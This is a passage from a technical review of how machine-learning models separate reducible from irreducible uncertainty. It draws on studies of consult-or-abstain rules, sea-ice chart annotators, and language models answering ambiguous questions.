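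In the X-ray example, a 50% prediction has a total log loss of 0.693 in both groups. Suppose the consulting fee is 0.1 and the penalty for abstaining is 0.5. For the ambiguous scans, consulting gives a loss of 0.793 including the fee, so it is best to abstain. For the clear scans that the model can't tell apart, consulting gives a loss of only 0.1, so it is best to consult. A rule based on total uncertainty would have to treat both groups the same way.

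Peale and colleagues prove that if the calibration error is $\varepsilon$ and the maximum loss is $B$, their method's average cost is at most $B\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best rule that uses only the cheap model's prediction. The same stored labels can be reused for any fee, penalty or suitable loss function, whereas a model trained to predict reducible loss did worse when the loss function changed.

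On synthetic data, their method clearly beat using total uncertainty to decide when to consult. On CIFAR-10H and two data sets of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, the advantage mostly disappeared once the lower-compute model was calibrated. In those data, groups with a high irreducible loss also tended to have a high total loss. Peale and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training or the way they grouped inputs, by predicted class and confidence. The grouping seems a likely cause, because it puts ambiguous images with poorly learned ones whenever the model is equally confident about them.

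### A mixture tested against ice charts

Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues compared the terms of a mixture with variation among four real annotators, all ice services: the US National Ice Center, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the Danish and Canadian services. Analysts at each service study satellite images and chart the share of the sea surface that ice covers, usually as a range such as 40–60%. The data set has 404 scenes from 2025. Two services charted 364 of them, and three charted the other 40.

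The variance of the labels also has a within-label term and a between-label term. A label treated as a uniform distribution over its range has a variance of one twelfth of its squared width. If one service reports 40–60% and another 70–80%, the average variance within labels is about 21 squared percentage points, and the variance between their midpoints, 50% and 75%, is about 156. Over the whole data set, about 83% of the variance was between services.

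The model is a single network that outputs two weighted Beta distributions over values between 0 and 1. This makes it closer to Bishop's mixture density network than to a mixture of complete experts, but the variance formula is the same. Training minimized the squared distance between the cumulative distributions of the prediction and the labels. Like other losses that score only the combined forecast, this loss does not determine how much of the variance is within components and how much is between them.

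Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues therefore added a second version with "decomposition matching". If $s_w$ and $s_b$ are the square roots of the model's within-component and between-component terms, and $t_w$ and $t_b$ are those of the labels, its loss is essentially

$$D+\lambda_w\,|s_w-t_w|+\lambda_b\,|s_b-t_b|,$$

where $D$ is the original loss and both $\lambda$s are 1. The last term applies only where at least two services labelled the same pixel. In the example above, $t_b$ is 12.5 percentage points, so the loss penalizes a model whose components are too close together as well as one whose components are too far apart.

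The table gives the between-component term's rank correlations on 81 test scenes, as averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Between-component term compared with | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between services | 0.107 ± 0.291 | 0.500 ± 0.018 |
| Model error | 0.635 ± 0.152 | 0.233 ± 0.110 |
| Width of the labels | 0.066 ± 0.431 | 0.616 ± 0.049 |

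The between-component term mostly tracked the model's errors without matching, as an epistemic measure might, but mostly tracked variation in the labels with matching. That variation is aleatoric for a model that doesn't know which service drew the chart. The formula and the data are the same in both columns, so in this case the training loss determined what the term measured. The average error of the forecasts was 5.7 percentage points without matching and 5.6 with it.

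In the last row, matching did not separate the two sources of label variation. The between-component term correlated more strongly with the width of the labels than with its target, the variation between services. The within-component and between-component terms had nearly the same correlation with a more direct measure of disagreement between the services (0.392 and 0.396). Some of this overlap may be real, because analysts may report wider ranges where the ice is harder to agree on.

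Both penalties were necessary. Matching only the between-component term raised its correlation with the variation between services to 0.491, but the within-component term's correlation with label width fell from 0.667 to 0.454. Tripling both penalties brought almost no improvement and raised the forecast error to 6.6 percentage points.

A large between-component share of the variance is weak evidence that the components capture real annotator variation. In a test on synthetic data where the model's input was pure noise, differences between components still made up 95% of the variance in the matched version, while the correlation with the true annotator variation was 0.01.

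The matched terms did not transfer well to other services. When Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues trained on Danish and National Ice Center charts and tested on Canadian and NOAA ones, the between-component term's correlation with the variation between services was below 0.2, with or without matching. They conclude that the uncertainty terms reflect the conventions of the services used in training. The test charts may also have contributed to the low correlation, because the Canadian and NOAA labels differed on only 7% of the pixels they shared, compared with 51% for the training pair.

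Transfer over time worked better, which complicates the case for matching. Models trained only on National Ice Center charts from 2018 to 2024 reached correlations of 0.519 and 0.528 on the 2025 scenes. One service's charts provide no variation between labels to match, so the between-component penalty can't explain these results. A mixture can apparently learn where annotators will disagree without training on examples of their disagreement, although this one failed to when trained on the 2025 scenes.

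### Existing measures on ambiguous inputs

Other tests compare ordinary uncertainty measures with observed variation. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) examined eight vision models on CIFAR-10H and a set of facial expressions, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between the models' uncertainty and annotator disagreement. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), the aleatoric estimate for facial expressions had a correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement, but the epistemic estimate's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.586. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), training on the disagreement itself raised the aleatoric estimate's correlation to 0.785, compared with 0.523 for a version that learned a variance without annotator labels.

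Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied language models on questions with several correct answers. They had no repeated labels, so they estimated the distribution of answers from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia with the question's key words. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two existing collections. They took the true epistemic uncertainty to be the divergence between the estimated distribution for a question and the model's own.

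The table gives the probability that a measure correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. Each TriviaQA question has one correct answer. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers' meanings | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
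| Mutual information, ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues explain the good results on TriviaQA mathematically. When only one answer is correct, a model that spreads its probability over many answers must give the correct one a low probability, so high entropy guarantees a large error. With several correct answers, the same spread may be right. If one member of an ensemble always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", their mutual information is maximal, yet their average would be perfect if both answers were equally likely. A mixture has the same problem when each expert covers one cluster.

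The argument doesn't depend on model size, so it should apply to much larger models. The measured scores are less certain because they depend on Wikipedia counts. Tomov and colleagues obtained similar distributions from other text collections, which supports the counts but not the assumption that a well-informed model should reproduce them. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. A model that always answers "Elsa" makes no factual mistake, but it has infinite epistemic uncertainty by this definition because it gives Anna a probability of zero.

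### Annotator errors, conventions and single outcomes

Annotators can disagree because the input is ambiguous, because one of them made a mistake or because they follow different rules. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) recounts that researchers traditionally treated disagreement as noise, but that more recent work often interprets it as genuine differences in judgment. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) claims that inconsistency between annotators "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity" of the task, which is too strong as a general rule. If doctors misread 10% of unambiguous X-rays, their labels for such a scan still have a variance of 0.09. That variance is irreducible when the goal is to predict a doctor's label, but not when it is to determine whether the bone is broken.

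The ice charts show how much conventions can matter. After conversion to a common scale, the National Ice Center's labels differed from NOAA's on 91% of the pixels they shared, while NOAA's differed from the Canadian service's on 7%. Ambiguity in the ice seems unlikely to explain most of that contrast. A model with the charting service as an input could presumably predict part of the difference, just as including the day of the week removes part of the variance in electricity load.

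Pairs of labels are also misleading if they are not independent. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, but the second doctor always copies the first. The labels then always agree, and the formula gives an epistemic variance of 0.25 when the correct value is zero. The radiologists who labeled Gao and colleagues' lung scans could revise their annotations after seeing the others', which probably removed some careless errors but also made the labels less independent. The estimate can also be too low, for example if one annotator always says "yes" and the other always says "no". Treating their labels as random draws from one pool then gives −0.25, which is easy to recognize as an error because a variance can't be negative.

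For many forecasting problems, there is no second label to collect. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Similarly, a grid has only one load at six o'clock on a given evening. Adding a second meter would help measure the meters' error, not how much the load could have varied. A forecaster could pair two evenings with similar weather, but half the squared difference between their loads would, on average, equal the noise variance plus half the squared difference between their expected loads. For an evening in a record heatwave, there may be no similar evening to pair it with.
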